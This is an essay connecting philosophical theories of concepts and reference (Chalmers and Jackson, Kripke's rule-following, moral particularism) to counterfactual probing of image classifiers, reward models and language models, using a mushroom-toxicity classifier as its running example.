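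A researcher can give a language model the missing fact in words: the mushroom looks like an edible species, but it contains a compound that stops liver cells from making proteins, and most people who eat it die within a fortnight. Calling the compound a toxin would make the test trivial. If the model calls this mushroom poisonous and an identical-looking one without the compound harmless, its verdicts distinguish toxicity from appearance for mushrooms described in text. A model that also accepts photographs may still sort photographed mushrooms by cap colour.

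Adequate reasoning is harder to define for a model than for a person. Chalmers and Jackson ignore ordinary limits of memory and attention and ask what a person could work out in principle. The classifier passes each photograph through a fixed series of layers and can't reason about it any further. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and may answer differently as a result. A researcher who counts only the answers given after such reasoning is already idealising the model's verdicts, and has to decide how far they can be improved before they stop being the model's own.

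Deference raises a different problem. Some people use "arthritis" for whatever doctors mean by it, and Chalmers and Jackson set such uses aside. The classifier's use is non-deferential only by default, because it has no thoughts about the annotators whose labels it learned from. A language model may change its verdict when told that mycologists disagree, either because it treats their opinion as evidence about the mushroom or because it uses the word for whatever they mean. A researcher can try to tell which by first giving the model a full description of the chemistry. If the verdict still follows the mycologists, the model is probably deferring to them.

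Chalmers and Jackson also suggest that some concepts have no definite application in scenarios very different from what we take the actual world to be like. The classifier's outputs don't show which scenarios these are, because it labels even a photograph of a bus "poisonous" or "not poisonous". If we count only cases within its training distribution, we exclude the deadly white mushroom, and the remaining cases cannot separate the four candidate referents. To a forager, though, the white mushroom is an ordinary possibility, and a language model that has read a field guide can treat it as one.

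### Concepts and background beliefs

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, whose 1999 paper Chalmers and Jackson were answering, accept that people can judge imagined cases without further investigation. They doubt that these judgments are a priori, because what we say about an imagined discovery depends partly on theories and methodological habits we absorbed from our scientific culture, such as a preference for simple explanations. A reasonable person with other background beliefs might judge differently.

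Chalmers and Jackson reply that a background belief can influence a verdict without justifying it. They take some belief, for example that the world is simple, and consider a scenario in which it is false. If the belief still influences the verdict there, it cannot justify that verdict, because nobody can base knowledge on a falsehood. At most, it explains how the person came to have a concept that works this way. If the belief has no influence there, it matters only in scenarios whose descriptions imply that it is true, so the person can infer it from the description and needs no outside evidence.

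A similar test is useful for language models because they learn the word "poisonous" and many facts about mushrooms from the same texts. A researcher could describe a world in which people eat death caps every day and thrive. A model that still calls the mushrooms poisonous may be repeating claims about real death caps from its training texts. If it calls them harmless, its answer follows the scenario rather than those claims, as an application conditional requires.

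But the reply to Block and Stalnaker is about justification. A verdict may be justified without outside evidence even if some people who have the concept could never reach it.

### Whether a concept brings the ability with it

Laurence and Margolis (2003), in *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*, deny that people know a priori how a concept such as WATER applies in each scenario. They are answering Jackson, who had suggested that we know some description of water a priori, roughly "the watery stuff of our acquaintance". Almost any such description could turn out to be wrong. A nomad who grew up in the Sahara may have the concept of water without knowing that it fills lakes. Putnam had pointed out that a new gas in the atmosphere could turn lemons from yellow to blue, and they would still be lemons.

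Chalmers and Jackson can accept these examples because their view does not require a description. Once somebody has told us about the gas, we judge that the blue fruits are lemons, and this is one more application conditional. Laurence and Margolis anticipate this reply and object that it takes for granted the meanings of the words that describe the scenario. Whether the small, yellow, tart fruits in a scenario are lemons may depend on how things are in the actual world, and what the words "fruit", "yellow" and "tart" apply to may depend on this too.

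The point about the actual world has an answer, since an application conditional treats its own scenario as actual. The point about the other words is more serious, especially for language models. Chalmers and Jackson describe scenarios in terms of physics and conscious experience, and assume that the thinker understands those terms. A language model that works only with text gets every scenario as text. Telling it that a compound attacks liver cells helps only if its concept LIVER refers to livers, and we can ask what fixes that reference, just as we asked about POISONOUS. The model's verdicts could then settle what one of its concepts refers to only if some of its other concepts already refer.

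Some theories of reference do not require the ability to give verdicts on cases. Melnyk describes two in *Conceptual and Linguistic Analysis*. According to Jerry Fodor, a person has the concept of water if she can think with an inner symbol that stands in the right causal relation to water. According to Ruth Millikan, a representation's history, in the individual or the species, fixes what it refers to. Neither theory requires the thinker to know which relation matters, or to be able to say what water would be if the lakes held XYZ.

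Jackson answers that causal theories depend on verdicts about cases such as Twin Earth. Laurence and Margolis reply that these theories have other support, including their explanations of how a representation can be mistaken, and that many people don't share the usual verdict about Twin Earth. The dispute is open. If Fodor or Millikan is right, a model's answers to hypothetical questions may be good evidence of what its concepts refer to, but do not fix it.

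Melnyk also objects to theories on which a thinker's own dispositions fix what a concept refers to, because not all of those dispositions can do so. A physics professor and her students all have the concept ELECTRON, although she would apply it in ways that they would not. Many people who have the concept SWAN are disposed to conclude, wrongly, that any swan is white. So only some of a thinker's dispositions belong to the concept, and Melnyk doubts that the thinker can tell which ones just by reflecting.

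For the mushroom classifier, this is the original problem again, because its disposition to mark red, warty mushrooms "poisonous" may be part of its concept or an error.

Chalmers and Jackson's conditions suggest that one way to separate out the errors is to discount any disposition the thinker would give up after learning more about the case. Somebody who hears about black swans in Australia stops inferring that a swan must be white. A language model may revise its verdicts in the same way when a researcher adds to the description, but the classifier cannot, because it has no way to take in the correction.

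Brigandt objects that even experts lack the ability in some cases. His example is the concept of a gene. From the 1920s, geneticists identified genes by their effects on an organism's traits. Molecular biologists later identified them as stretches of DNA that code for a product, and by the 1970s expected a single structural definition to cover them all. The two approaches can give different counts. In one region of DNA, the achaete-scute complex, the older methods had suggested five genes, but molecular research found four.

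Biologists have discovered that a cell may make one protein by joining RNA copied from several separate stretches of DNA, sometimes on different chromosomes. Whether biologists count each stretch as a gene or all of them together as one scattered gene depends on what they are trying to explain. Brigandt concludes that having the concept of a gene did not enable anyone to say in advance how it would apply to such discoveries.

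Chalmers and Jackson could reply that many concepts are partly indeterminate, as they already accept. They discuss "rheumatism", which came to stand for a syndrome after doctors found several underlying diseases. People could just as reasonably have kept the word for the most common of those diseases. On this view, the earlier concept was indeterminate on this point, and a slightly different concept later replaced it. The same could be true of "gene". This reply preserves the account but leaves gaps in the intension just where new discoveries make a verdict interesting.

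### Verdicts that vary

Verdicts may vary in ways that are worse than occasional gaps. Jackson often writes as if a tacit theory guides our verdicts, but Stich and Weinberg (2001), in *Jackson's Empirical Assumptions*, point out that many psychologists disagree. On one alternative view, a person compares a new case with stored examples of the category and counts it as a member if it is similar enough to one of them. In more complex versions, recent experience affects which examples come to mind and how much similarity is enough. The same person could then judge the same case differently on two occasions.

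On Chalmers and Jackson's view, verdicts need not come from a tacit theory, since a store of examples could produce good ones. But each scenario must have one verdict, apart from the gaps they allow. If a person's verdict depends on what she happened to see that morning, someone has to decide which of her possible verdicts counts.

Stich and Weinberg also report a survey that put a Gettier case to people of different cultural backgrounds. In the case, Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. He does not know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Among people of European background, 74% answered that Bob "only believes" that Jill drives an American car. Among people of East Asian background, 57% answered that he "really knows" it, as did 61% of those with an Indian or Pakistani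 background. Several later attempts to repeat the survey did not find the cultural difference, so these figures are weak evidence that it exists, but they illustrate what Jackson would have to explain if it did.

In *Folk Psychology and Tacit Theories*, an exchange of letters by Jackson, Mason and Stich, Jackson says that two groups whose verdicts really differ have different concepts, unless one group is confused. This is natural to say about people who insist that XYZ counts as water, but if we apply it freely to models, they can hardly ever be wrong. A classifier that reliably marks the white mushroom "not poisonous" would simply have a concept that excludes white mushrooms. Jackson needs the exception for confusion, and to apply it to a model we would need some standard for a confused verdict.

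Yablo (1998), in *Textbook Kripkeanism & the Open Texture of Concepts*, questions whether having a concept could settle all its future applications, even for a clear-headed thinker. He discusses Mark Wilson's example of druids who have never seen an aeroplane. If they first saw one flying overhead, they might classify it as a bird, but not if they first found one crashed in the jungle. Their concept and the aeroplane are the same in both stories, and only the order of events differs. Philosophers call this openness to unforeseen cases open texture.

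One can add the order of discovery to the description of the scenario, so that each version gets its own verdict. Yablo thinks this concedes too much, because the verdict then applies to a world as seen from a certain standpoint, and the concept alone doesn't settle what is a bird in that world. Chalmers and Jackson could answer that the druids' concept was indeterminate about aeroplanes, or that aeroplanes were too remote from what the druids took for granted.

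But Yablo has a more general worry, which also applies to ordinary cases. Two rational people who share a concept can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, because one demands more evidence than the other or cares more about simplicity. If so, the concept they share does not contain a verdict for every body of evidence. Similarly, two copies of the mushroom classifier might be trained on the same photographs in different orders and end up classifying the white mushroom differently. It would be odd to infer that the order of the photographs gave them concepts of different things.

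### Whether the cases need something in common

Even if all these difficulties have answers and a model's verdicts form a stable intension, the things it marks "poisonous" might have nothing in common except the mark. This raises the question of whether the model has a concept at all.

Jackson thinks the cases a learner groups together must share a pattern. After hearing a finite number of sentences, we can tell whether new ones are grammatical. He argues in the letters that we could not do this unless some pattern united the grammatical ones. We can recognise the pattern without being able to state it. He compares this to a child who can tell whether any figure is a circle but doesn't know a definition. If a figure isn't a circle, she can point to the bump that spoils it, and if someone drew it on stretchy rubber, she could pull it into shape.

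Stich and Mason object that linguists can always write several sets of rules that pick out the same sentences, so it is unclear which set an ordinary speaker knows. Jackson answers that the speaker knows the pattern, and that different formulas may describe the same pattern, just as several definitions describe the same shape, a circle. This answer works for formulas that give the same verdicts on every possible case. Kripke's rule-following argument raises a harder problem, about rules that give the same verdicts only on the cases a learner has met so far.

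Jackson's child can do more than sort, which he says distinguishes her from the chicken sexers in the story philosophers tell, who can sort chicks by sex without any idea how they do it. By this standard, the language models that Mayne and colleagues tested look more like the chicken sexers, because they seldom found the smallest change that would reverse their own verdict.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with someone who judges an action wrong because it broke a promise. She decides it was right when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again when she learns that it led to many more deaths. Her verdicts evidently depend on ordinary descriptive facts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that right actions must therefore have something in common that we could in principle describe without moral words. Otherwise, nobody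 could learn from examples how to apply the word "right" to new cases.

Their opponents are moral particularists, who deny that morality rests on general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces this outlook back to Aristotle. Jonathan Dancy, one of its best-known modern defenders, argues that the same fact can count for an action in one case and not in another. Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) recounts two of Dancy's examples. Having borrowed a book is usually a reason to return it, but perhaps not if I learn that the lender had stolen it. Pain usually counts against an action, but not when a parent has to hurt a child to remove a pin from her heel.

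These examples do not show that the cases lack a pattern. A complicated rule could specify when borrowing matters, much as the rule "blue or small, but not both" makes the effect of an object's colour depend on its size. According to Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy allows that experience of particular cases can equip people for new ones, and that a principle can remind them how important a feature can be.

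John McDowell makes the stronger claim that the actions a moral term covers may have nothing in common that someone outside the moral outlook could recognise, which philosophers call shapelessness. An outsider might therefore be unable to learn how to apply the term to new cases. McDowell still accepts that two actions cannot differ morally without also differing in some other way.

Whether things have a shape in this sense depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. Toxic mushrooms can be red, white or brown, so an outsider who could describe only their appearance might find nothing that united them. The common feature is obvious once he can describe what they do to people who eat them. McDowell thinks that for some moral terms, only moral vocabulary can describe the common feature. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue in reply that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that a term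 applies to things because of how they are. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness and concludes that their arguments against it are not compelling.

### The rule that a finite program guarantees

A trained network's finite list of parameters is already a rule of a kind, which settles part of this dispute. Taken alone, this is a weak result. There are only finitely many possible photographs of a given size, so even a random division of them into two groups would fit a finite rule that lists each photograph with its group.

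The network's rule, however, is far shorter than a complete list of its verdicts. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. There are therefore 256^150,528 possible photographs, a figure with more than 362,000 digits. A complete list of verdicts needs one bit for each of them, while a network with 25 million parameters of 32 bits each takes up only 800 million bits. Networks of that design can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to divide the photographs in two, whatever their parameters. In this sense Jackson is right that a learner's verdicts have a pattern.

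But nothing guarantees that the network's verdicts follow a pattern a person could state, since the training algorithm rewards correct labels whether or not the result is easy to describe. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 2^1,561 strings of 100 words, while the network's parameters allow 2^800,000,000 settings. This comparison does not prove that a short rule is unavailable, because many settings produce the same verdicts and many people would tolerate a rule with a few exceptions. For the mushroom classifier, "red cap with pale warts" might do very well.

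The network's rule also starts from pixel brightnesses, and English has no words for most combinations of them. A researcher can restate the rule in terms of caps and gills only if those features match distinctions the network makes, and they may not.

McDowell could accept all of this. A formula with 25 million numbers would not enable an outsider to see what cruel actions have in common, even if it sorted actions as competent people do. A human brain is also finite, so a person's moral verdicts presumably follow a similarly unhelpful rule. Jackson himself distinguishes the pattern in the sentences from the pattern in the brain that recognises them. The argument from finite programs establishes that there is a pattern in the verdicts. The concept's extension would have that same pattern only if all the verdicts were correct.

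## How counterfactual probes reveal a model's implicit criteria

A researcher can look for the pattern in a model's verdicts without asking the model to describe it. She lists rules the model might be following, collects its verdicts on cases where those rules give different verdicts, and discards every rule that the model's verdicts contradict. If one rule survives, she uses it to predict the model's verdicts on held-out cases. The researcher chooses the cases herself, whereas Mayne and colleagues asked models to find revealing cases and got poor results.

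### Eliminating candidate rules

Suppose mushrooms differ in ten features, such as a red cap, pale warts and a ring on the stem. A classifier marks a mushroom "poisonous" exactly when it has every feature on a list, but the researcher doesn't know the list. Each feature may be on it or not, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 candidate rules. A series of k yes-or-no probes has at most 2^k possible outcomes, and the researcher needs a different outcome for each rule. She therefore needs at least ten probes, and ten are sure to be enough only if each one splits the remaining candidates in half.

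She can easily find such probes by starting with a mushroom that has all ten features, which every candidate rule counts as poisonous, and removing one feature at a time. If the verdict changes when she removes the ring, the ring is on the list, and otherwise it isn't. Either answer eliminates half of the remaining rules. A mushroom with none of the ten features would be a much worse probe, because only the rule with an empty list counts it as poisonous. The verdict would probably eliminate that one rule and leave 1,023. If every probe eliminated only one rule, she might need 1,023 of them.

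The calculation assumes that the right rule is among the candidates, but a held-out case can show that all of them are wrong. Suppose the classifier marks a mushroom "poisonous" if it has at least nine of the ten features. Removing any single feature makes no difference, so the researcher will conclude that the list of required features is empty and the classifier marks everything "poisonous". She will discover her mistake when she tries a held-out mushroom with only five of the features, which the classifier won't mark "poisonous".

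The calculation also assumes that the model always gives the same verdict on the same case. A language model may not, and one stray answer could eliminate the right rule. A researcher can allow for this by repeating probes and lowering the probability of rules that conflict with a verdict instead of eliminating them, but she will then need more than ten probes.

### Four kinds of probe

In the example, the researcher could remove one feature without changing anything else. This is harder with real photographs and texts. If she edits a white cap to make it red, she may also change its contrast with the background or leave traces of the editing program. Some changes too small for a person to notice can reverse a network's classification, so a reversal does not prove that the colour caused it.

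Changing only one feature of a text is harder still. Adding an example to a chatbot's response, for instance, also makes it longer. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and this can also affect the result. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models, which score chatbots' responses, favour or penalise text according to how closely it resembles the style of particular language models. An edited response might therefore gain or lose points because of the rewriting model's style.

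A researcher can also set two cues in conflict instead of changing one feature, for example by putting a red, warty cap on the stem and gills of a harmless mushroom. The network's classification shows which cue prevails in that combination. But that cue may prevail only because it is more prominent, and the training data may have contained nothing like the resulting mushroom.

She can also remove a cue, such as the colour in a photograph. If the classifier then makes more mistakes, it may have been relying on colour, although the warts may also have become harder to see. If it makes no more mistakes, it may have switched to a cue it would otherwise have ignored.

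A researcher can describe a hypothetical case in words to a model that takes language. Rudolf Carnap imagined a similar test in 1955, in which a robot receives a definition and a description of an individual and answers whether the definition applies. In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen ran a version of this test on GPT-4 in October 2023, using short descriptions from Wikipedia. GPT-4 denied that one object was a planet under all three definitions Allen tried, although the database Wikidata listed it as one.

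Allen thinks the database was probably wrong, but GPT-4's verdict depended largely on the wording of the description. The object was described as a brown dwarf, and GPT-4 explained that a brown dwarf is not a planet. Under one definition, it added that the description didn't mention an orbit around the Sun. Allen had instructed it to answer "negative" whenever it lacked information, so an omission could count against an object as much as a stated fact. Chalmers and Jackson's rule against near-synonyms would not exclude a description like this one, since "brown dwarf" is not a synonym of anything in the question.

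### Shape against texture

The best-known cue-conflict experiment concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image classifiers that detect small local patterns and combine them over successive layers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested four CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many researchers had believed that CNNs recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do.

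The networks recognised silhouettes and outline drawings much worse than people did. This may have been because the images lacked texture, or only because they looked so unlike photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used a style-transfer program to combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories. All four networks had classified the original pictures correctly.

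People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture, and told them that there was no right answer. The experimenters calculated shape bias as

n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that named the shape's category and n_t the number that named the texture's. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. For the other networks it ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. Its shape bias was 81%. The preference for texture evidently depended on the training pictures and was not built into the design of the network.

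Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading of the cue-conflict results. They point out that the textures included colours and pieces of outline, and that the style-transfer program spread them over the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

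The background seems to matter. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a test with images that had texture only inside the object's outline. Ordinary networks gained about as much shape bias from this change as from training on stylised pictures, though the change could not have taught them anything about shape.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that the cue a network follows when cues conflict need not be the one it relies on in ordinary pictures. They tested reliance by suppressing one cue at a time. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting each picture into nine squares and shuffling them. Shuffling 36 smaller squares also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table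 gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for twenty people and some of the networks.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

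With basic training, ResNet-50 performed fairly well when texture was reduced but very badly when local shapes were disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance.

The comparison is not quite even, however. Their measurements, made at almost the same settings, show that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates block-like edges, which may themselves mislead a network. The experiment is good evidence that ResNet-50 needs local shape, but weaker evidence that it can do without texture.

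Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the shape-bias score ignores how much a network recognises overall. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. This is a practical problem because CNNs recognise little in the cue-conflict images. When they could give any ImageNet label, on average they named the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time.

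Kim and colleagues instead made pictures that show one cue at a time, such as the shape of a clock or the texture of a strawberry. For each picture they found the rank r of the correct label in the network's list of answers, then averaged 1/r over all pictures, so that second place counted for half as much as first. ResNet-50 did almost equally well on both cues. Texture's share of its combined score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But none of these pictures contained conflicting cues, so the result does not predict which cue ResNet-50 would follow in a conflict.

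Networks that learn from both pictures and text seem to rely less on texture. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, came closest to people among the networks Burgert and colleagues tested. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language to guide a vision network's training shifts its answers from texture towards shape, though the evidence comes from cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in all three versions they tested of OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP. They found the same preference in DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, so language may not be the explanation. All these networks process images, and a chatbot that uses one of them may weigh the same cues differently.

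### Criteria behind choices between texts

Researchers have also tried to recover the criteria that models and people use to judge text. A reward model gives each response a single score without reasons, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. A language-model judge usually writes reasoning before it chooses between two responses. However, *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the dominant method of training judges rewards them only for correct verdicts and does not directly teach them which criteria to choose or how to weigh those criteria.

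Researchers have to propose criteria before they can test whether a model uses them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses a foraging task in which mushrooms differ in colour, shape and weight. With so few features, a researcher can list them all and ask people which ones they care about. But two chatbot responses can differ in too many ways to list, and a reward model cannot state which differences affect its scores.

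Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, have a language model propose the criteria. They show it pairs of responses, along with the choice that somebody made, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar principles, keep one from each group, and count how often it gives the right and the wrong answer on the original pairs. The best principles form a short list, called a constitution, which a language model then follows when it judges new pairs. The aim is to find the constitution c that maximises

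agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n,

where p_o stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices that language model M makes when it follows c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed.

"Inverse Constitutional AI" presented a method for inferring a constitution, a list of written principles, from choices between pairs of responses. It first tested the method on choices that followed known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the constitutions often came close to those rules. It then reversed human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, so that a language model with ordinary preferences would usually disagree with them. It used 324 pairs to find the principles and another 324 to test them. With the constitution, the language model agreed with 61% of the reversed choices, compared with 34% for the standard AI judge without one. The principles clearly helped, although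 reversing the standard judge's answers would have given about 66%.

On a smaller version of this test, the same constitutions improved GPT-4o's predictions but left GPT-3.5-Turbo no better than chance. How well a written principle predicts choices therefore depends on the model that interprets it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for differences between responses before asking anybody to describe them. They convert each response into a list of numbers and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features, then finds 32 recurring differences in each dataset. About four are active for a typical pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". To estimate a feature's effect, Movva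 and colleagues fit the formula

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ),

where y = 1 means that the first response won, z_j is the value of feature j, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The constants α, β_j and γ come from the data. A large positive or negative β_j means that the feature is associated with winning or losing, even after allowing for length.

The measure of prediction was AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the choices averaged 0.766, so a handful of features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. These results are for the numerical features, which the verbal descriptions only approximate. The descriptions have some independent support from a dataset in which raters explained their choices. At least one active feature matched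 the rater's explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

A feature may predict people's choices without being the reason for them. In one dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters may have disliked the irrelevance. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

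A reward model, unlike a human rater, scores an edited response independently of the original. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test each proposed criterion twice, adding the relevant behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The criterion passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of criteria would pass.

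When GPT-4o proposed the criteria, between 35% and 38% passed the editing test, depending on the reward model. He and colleagues then trained smaller language models to propose criteria, using earlier passes and failures as feedback, and the pass rate rose to between 38% and 48%. These models scored between 82% and 92% on the paper's measure of preference prediction, against 75% to 79% for GPT-4o. Their explanations could predict a reward model's preferences well even though more than half of the criteria failed the editing test. Some of those failures may reflect clumsy edits. In other cases the criterion may only have correlated with whatever raised the score.

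### What a successful prediction supports

Suppose "red cap with pale warts" predicts the mushroom classifier's verdict on all 300 held-out photographs. If the rule were wrong about 1% of such photographs, its chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99^300, or roughly 5%. The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that the rule's error rate is below 1%. If she had used the same photographs to choose among all 1,024 candidate rules, any of them might have succeeded by luck, so she would need nearly 1,000 photographs to be equally confident in whichever rule she chose.

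Like the company's accuracy figures, this result says little about cases outside the range that the photographs came from.

Predicting a classifier's verdicts on mushroom photographs from the colour of the cap does not show that the cap affects the verdict. If every red-capped mushroom in the collection also has a ringed stem, and no other mushroom does, a rule about rings will predict just as well. A researcher can test the two features separately by editing the photographs. If the verdict changes when she makes the cap white but not when she removes the ring, then on these photographs the classifier uses the colour of the cap, or something else that changed with it. The edits do not show how the network represents that colour, which researchers investigate by intervening on its activations.

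A criterion that predicts a model's outputs on one set of cases may fail on another, even if both sets are well designed. ResNet-50 usually classifies an image of a cat with an elephant's skin by its texture, but it still recognises most ordinary photographs after a filter has removed about half of their texture. Someone who concluded from the first result that the model relies on texture would have expected many more mistakes on the filtered photographs.

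## Why a finite set of verdicts leaves the referent open

If one rule fits every verdict a researcher has collected, so do many others that differ from it only on untested cases. Saul Kripke turned this familiar problem about evidence into a problem about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented an argument, which he found in Wittgenstein but did not endorse, that no fact about a person determines which of these rules she was following.

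### Plus and quus

Imagine a woman who has added many numbers, but none as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has made a mistake, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done so far fits quus as well as plus. If she meant quus, the answer that fits her past use of the word is 5.

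The sceptic does not deny that 68 plus 57 is 125, or that the woman's memory is good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, he lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, and asks which of them made "plus" stand for addition. He is asking for a reference-fixing fact, so she cannot answer him just by collecting more evidence. (Sherburn and colleagues' "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" is a rule of the same sort.)

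She might reply that she learned a general method of counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant something that agrees with counting for small heaps and always gives 5 for larger ones. He can reinterpret the words of any further instruction in the same way. A model's inability to state its rule is therefore less of a special handicap than it seems. Even if a chatbot could say correctly that it sorts mushrooms by toxicity, something would still have to fix what its word "toxicity" refers to.

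Kripke thinks an answer to the sceptic must identify a fact that singles out addition, so that 125 is the correct answer, and must show why the woman is justified in giving that answer. Philosophers disagree about what the second requirement means. The mushroom classifier has no reasons for its outputs, so we can set that requirement aside and still ask what singles out one candidate referent.

### The limits of a person's dispositions

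The woman had never added 68 and 57, but she would have said 125 if asked. According to the dispositional reply, what she meant depends on all the answers she was disposed to give, including those she never gave. This reply is likely to appeal to anyone who uses counterfactual probes to find out what a model's concept refers to.

Kripke objects that a speaker's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Her dispositions then fit both plus and the new quus, just as her past answers fit both plus and the original quus.

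Simon Blackburn answers that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that will never arise. A fragile glass would break if struck on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before anyone could get it there. Perhaps the woman's disposition to add extends to enormous numbers in the same way. Paul Boghossian replies that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing its physical make-up, but the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add enormous numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we can't infer from that how well she is disposed to play now.

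Boghossian's reply also raises a problem for Chalmers and Jackson, who ask what a thinker could work out without limits on memory or attention. If removing those limits amounts to giving her a different mind, her verdicts may no longer be evidence of what her own concept refers to.

Kripke has two other objections to the dispositional reply: people are disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition determines only what someone would say, whereas meaning determines what she ought to say. David Lewis looked outside the speaker for what fixes her meaning, and appealed to addition being a more natural function than quaddition.

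### Which rule the examples exemplify

According to *The Exemplification of Rules* (Watts 2012), Philip Pettit set out to explain how a finite set of examples can represent a determinate rule when one can extrapolate indefinitely many rules from any such set. He distinguishes instantiating a rule from exemplifying it. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 instantiates every rule that it fits, but whether it exemplifies a rule depends on who is looking at it. If the series inclines a child to continue with 10, 12 and 14, then for that child it can exemplify "add 2" and none of the others. A creature with different inclinations might learn a different rule from the same numbers.

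Pettit holds that an inclination alone is not enough for following a rule, because it would make every response correct. *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* (Pettit 2023) adds two social practices. People act together, which requires them to think of a kind of thing as something they both have in mind. They also teach and learn from one another, which leads them to assume that when two of them classify a thing differently, at least one is wrong. Training can get a pigeon to peck at pear-shaped boxes, but Pettit denies in *Pettit's Wittgenstein* that the pigeon is following a rule, because it isn't trying to get anything right.

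Like the pigeon, the mushroom classifier has something like a trained inclination to treat new photographs in a certain way, but it has no notion of a shared kind and cannot detect when its labels differ from the annotators'. The question that matters for a classifier is what makes its representations right or wrong. Pettit allows that this question arises even for simple animals and robots, but he treats it as separate from the rule-following problem, which is about how a thinker can guide herself by a property she cannot define.

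His proposal still helps explain what training does. The rule that a network extends to new cases depends on the network as well as on the labelled photographs it was trained on, so different learners can extract different rules from the same photographs.

### A network with fixed weights

After training, a company usually stops changing a classifier's parameters, or weights, and engineers call the network frozen. Its weights determine an output for every photograph of the permitted size, including photographs that nobody will ever take. The network performs the same series of calculations on each one, so no photograph is too difficult for it in the way an enormous number is too difficult for the woman.

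One of Kripke's objections to saying that a machine embodies addition was that a real machine accepts only finitely many numbers. This is a serious objection for an adding machine, because addition covers infinitely many. But a classifier that takes photographs of one size has only finitely many possible inputs, and it labels all of them. There is therefore a complete fact about which function from photographs to labels it computes. That fact would fix the reference of the classifier's concept if the concept referred to whatever the classifier marks "poisonous". If some of its verdicts could be mistakes, something more is needed to fix the reference.

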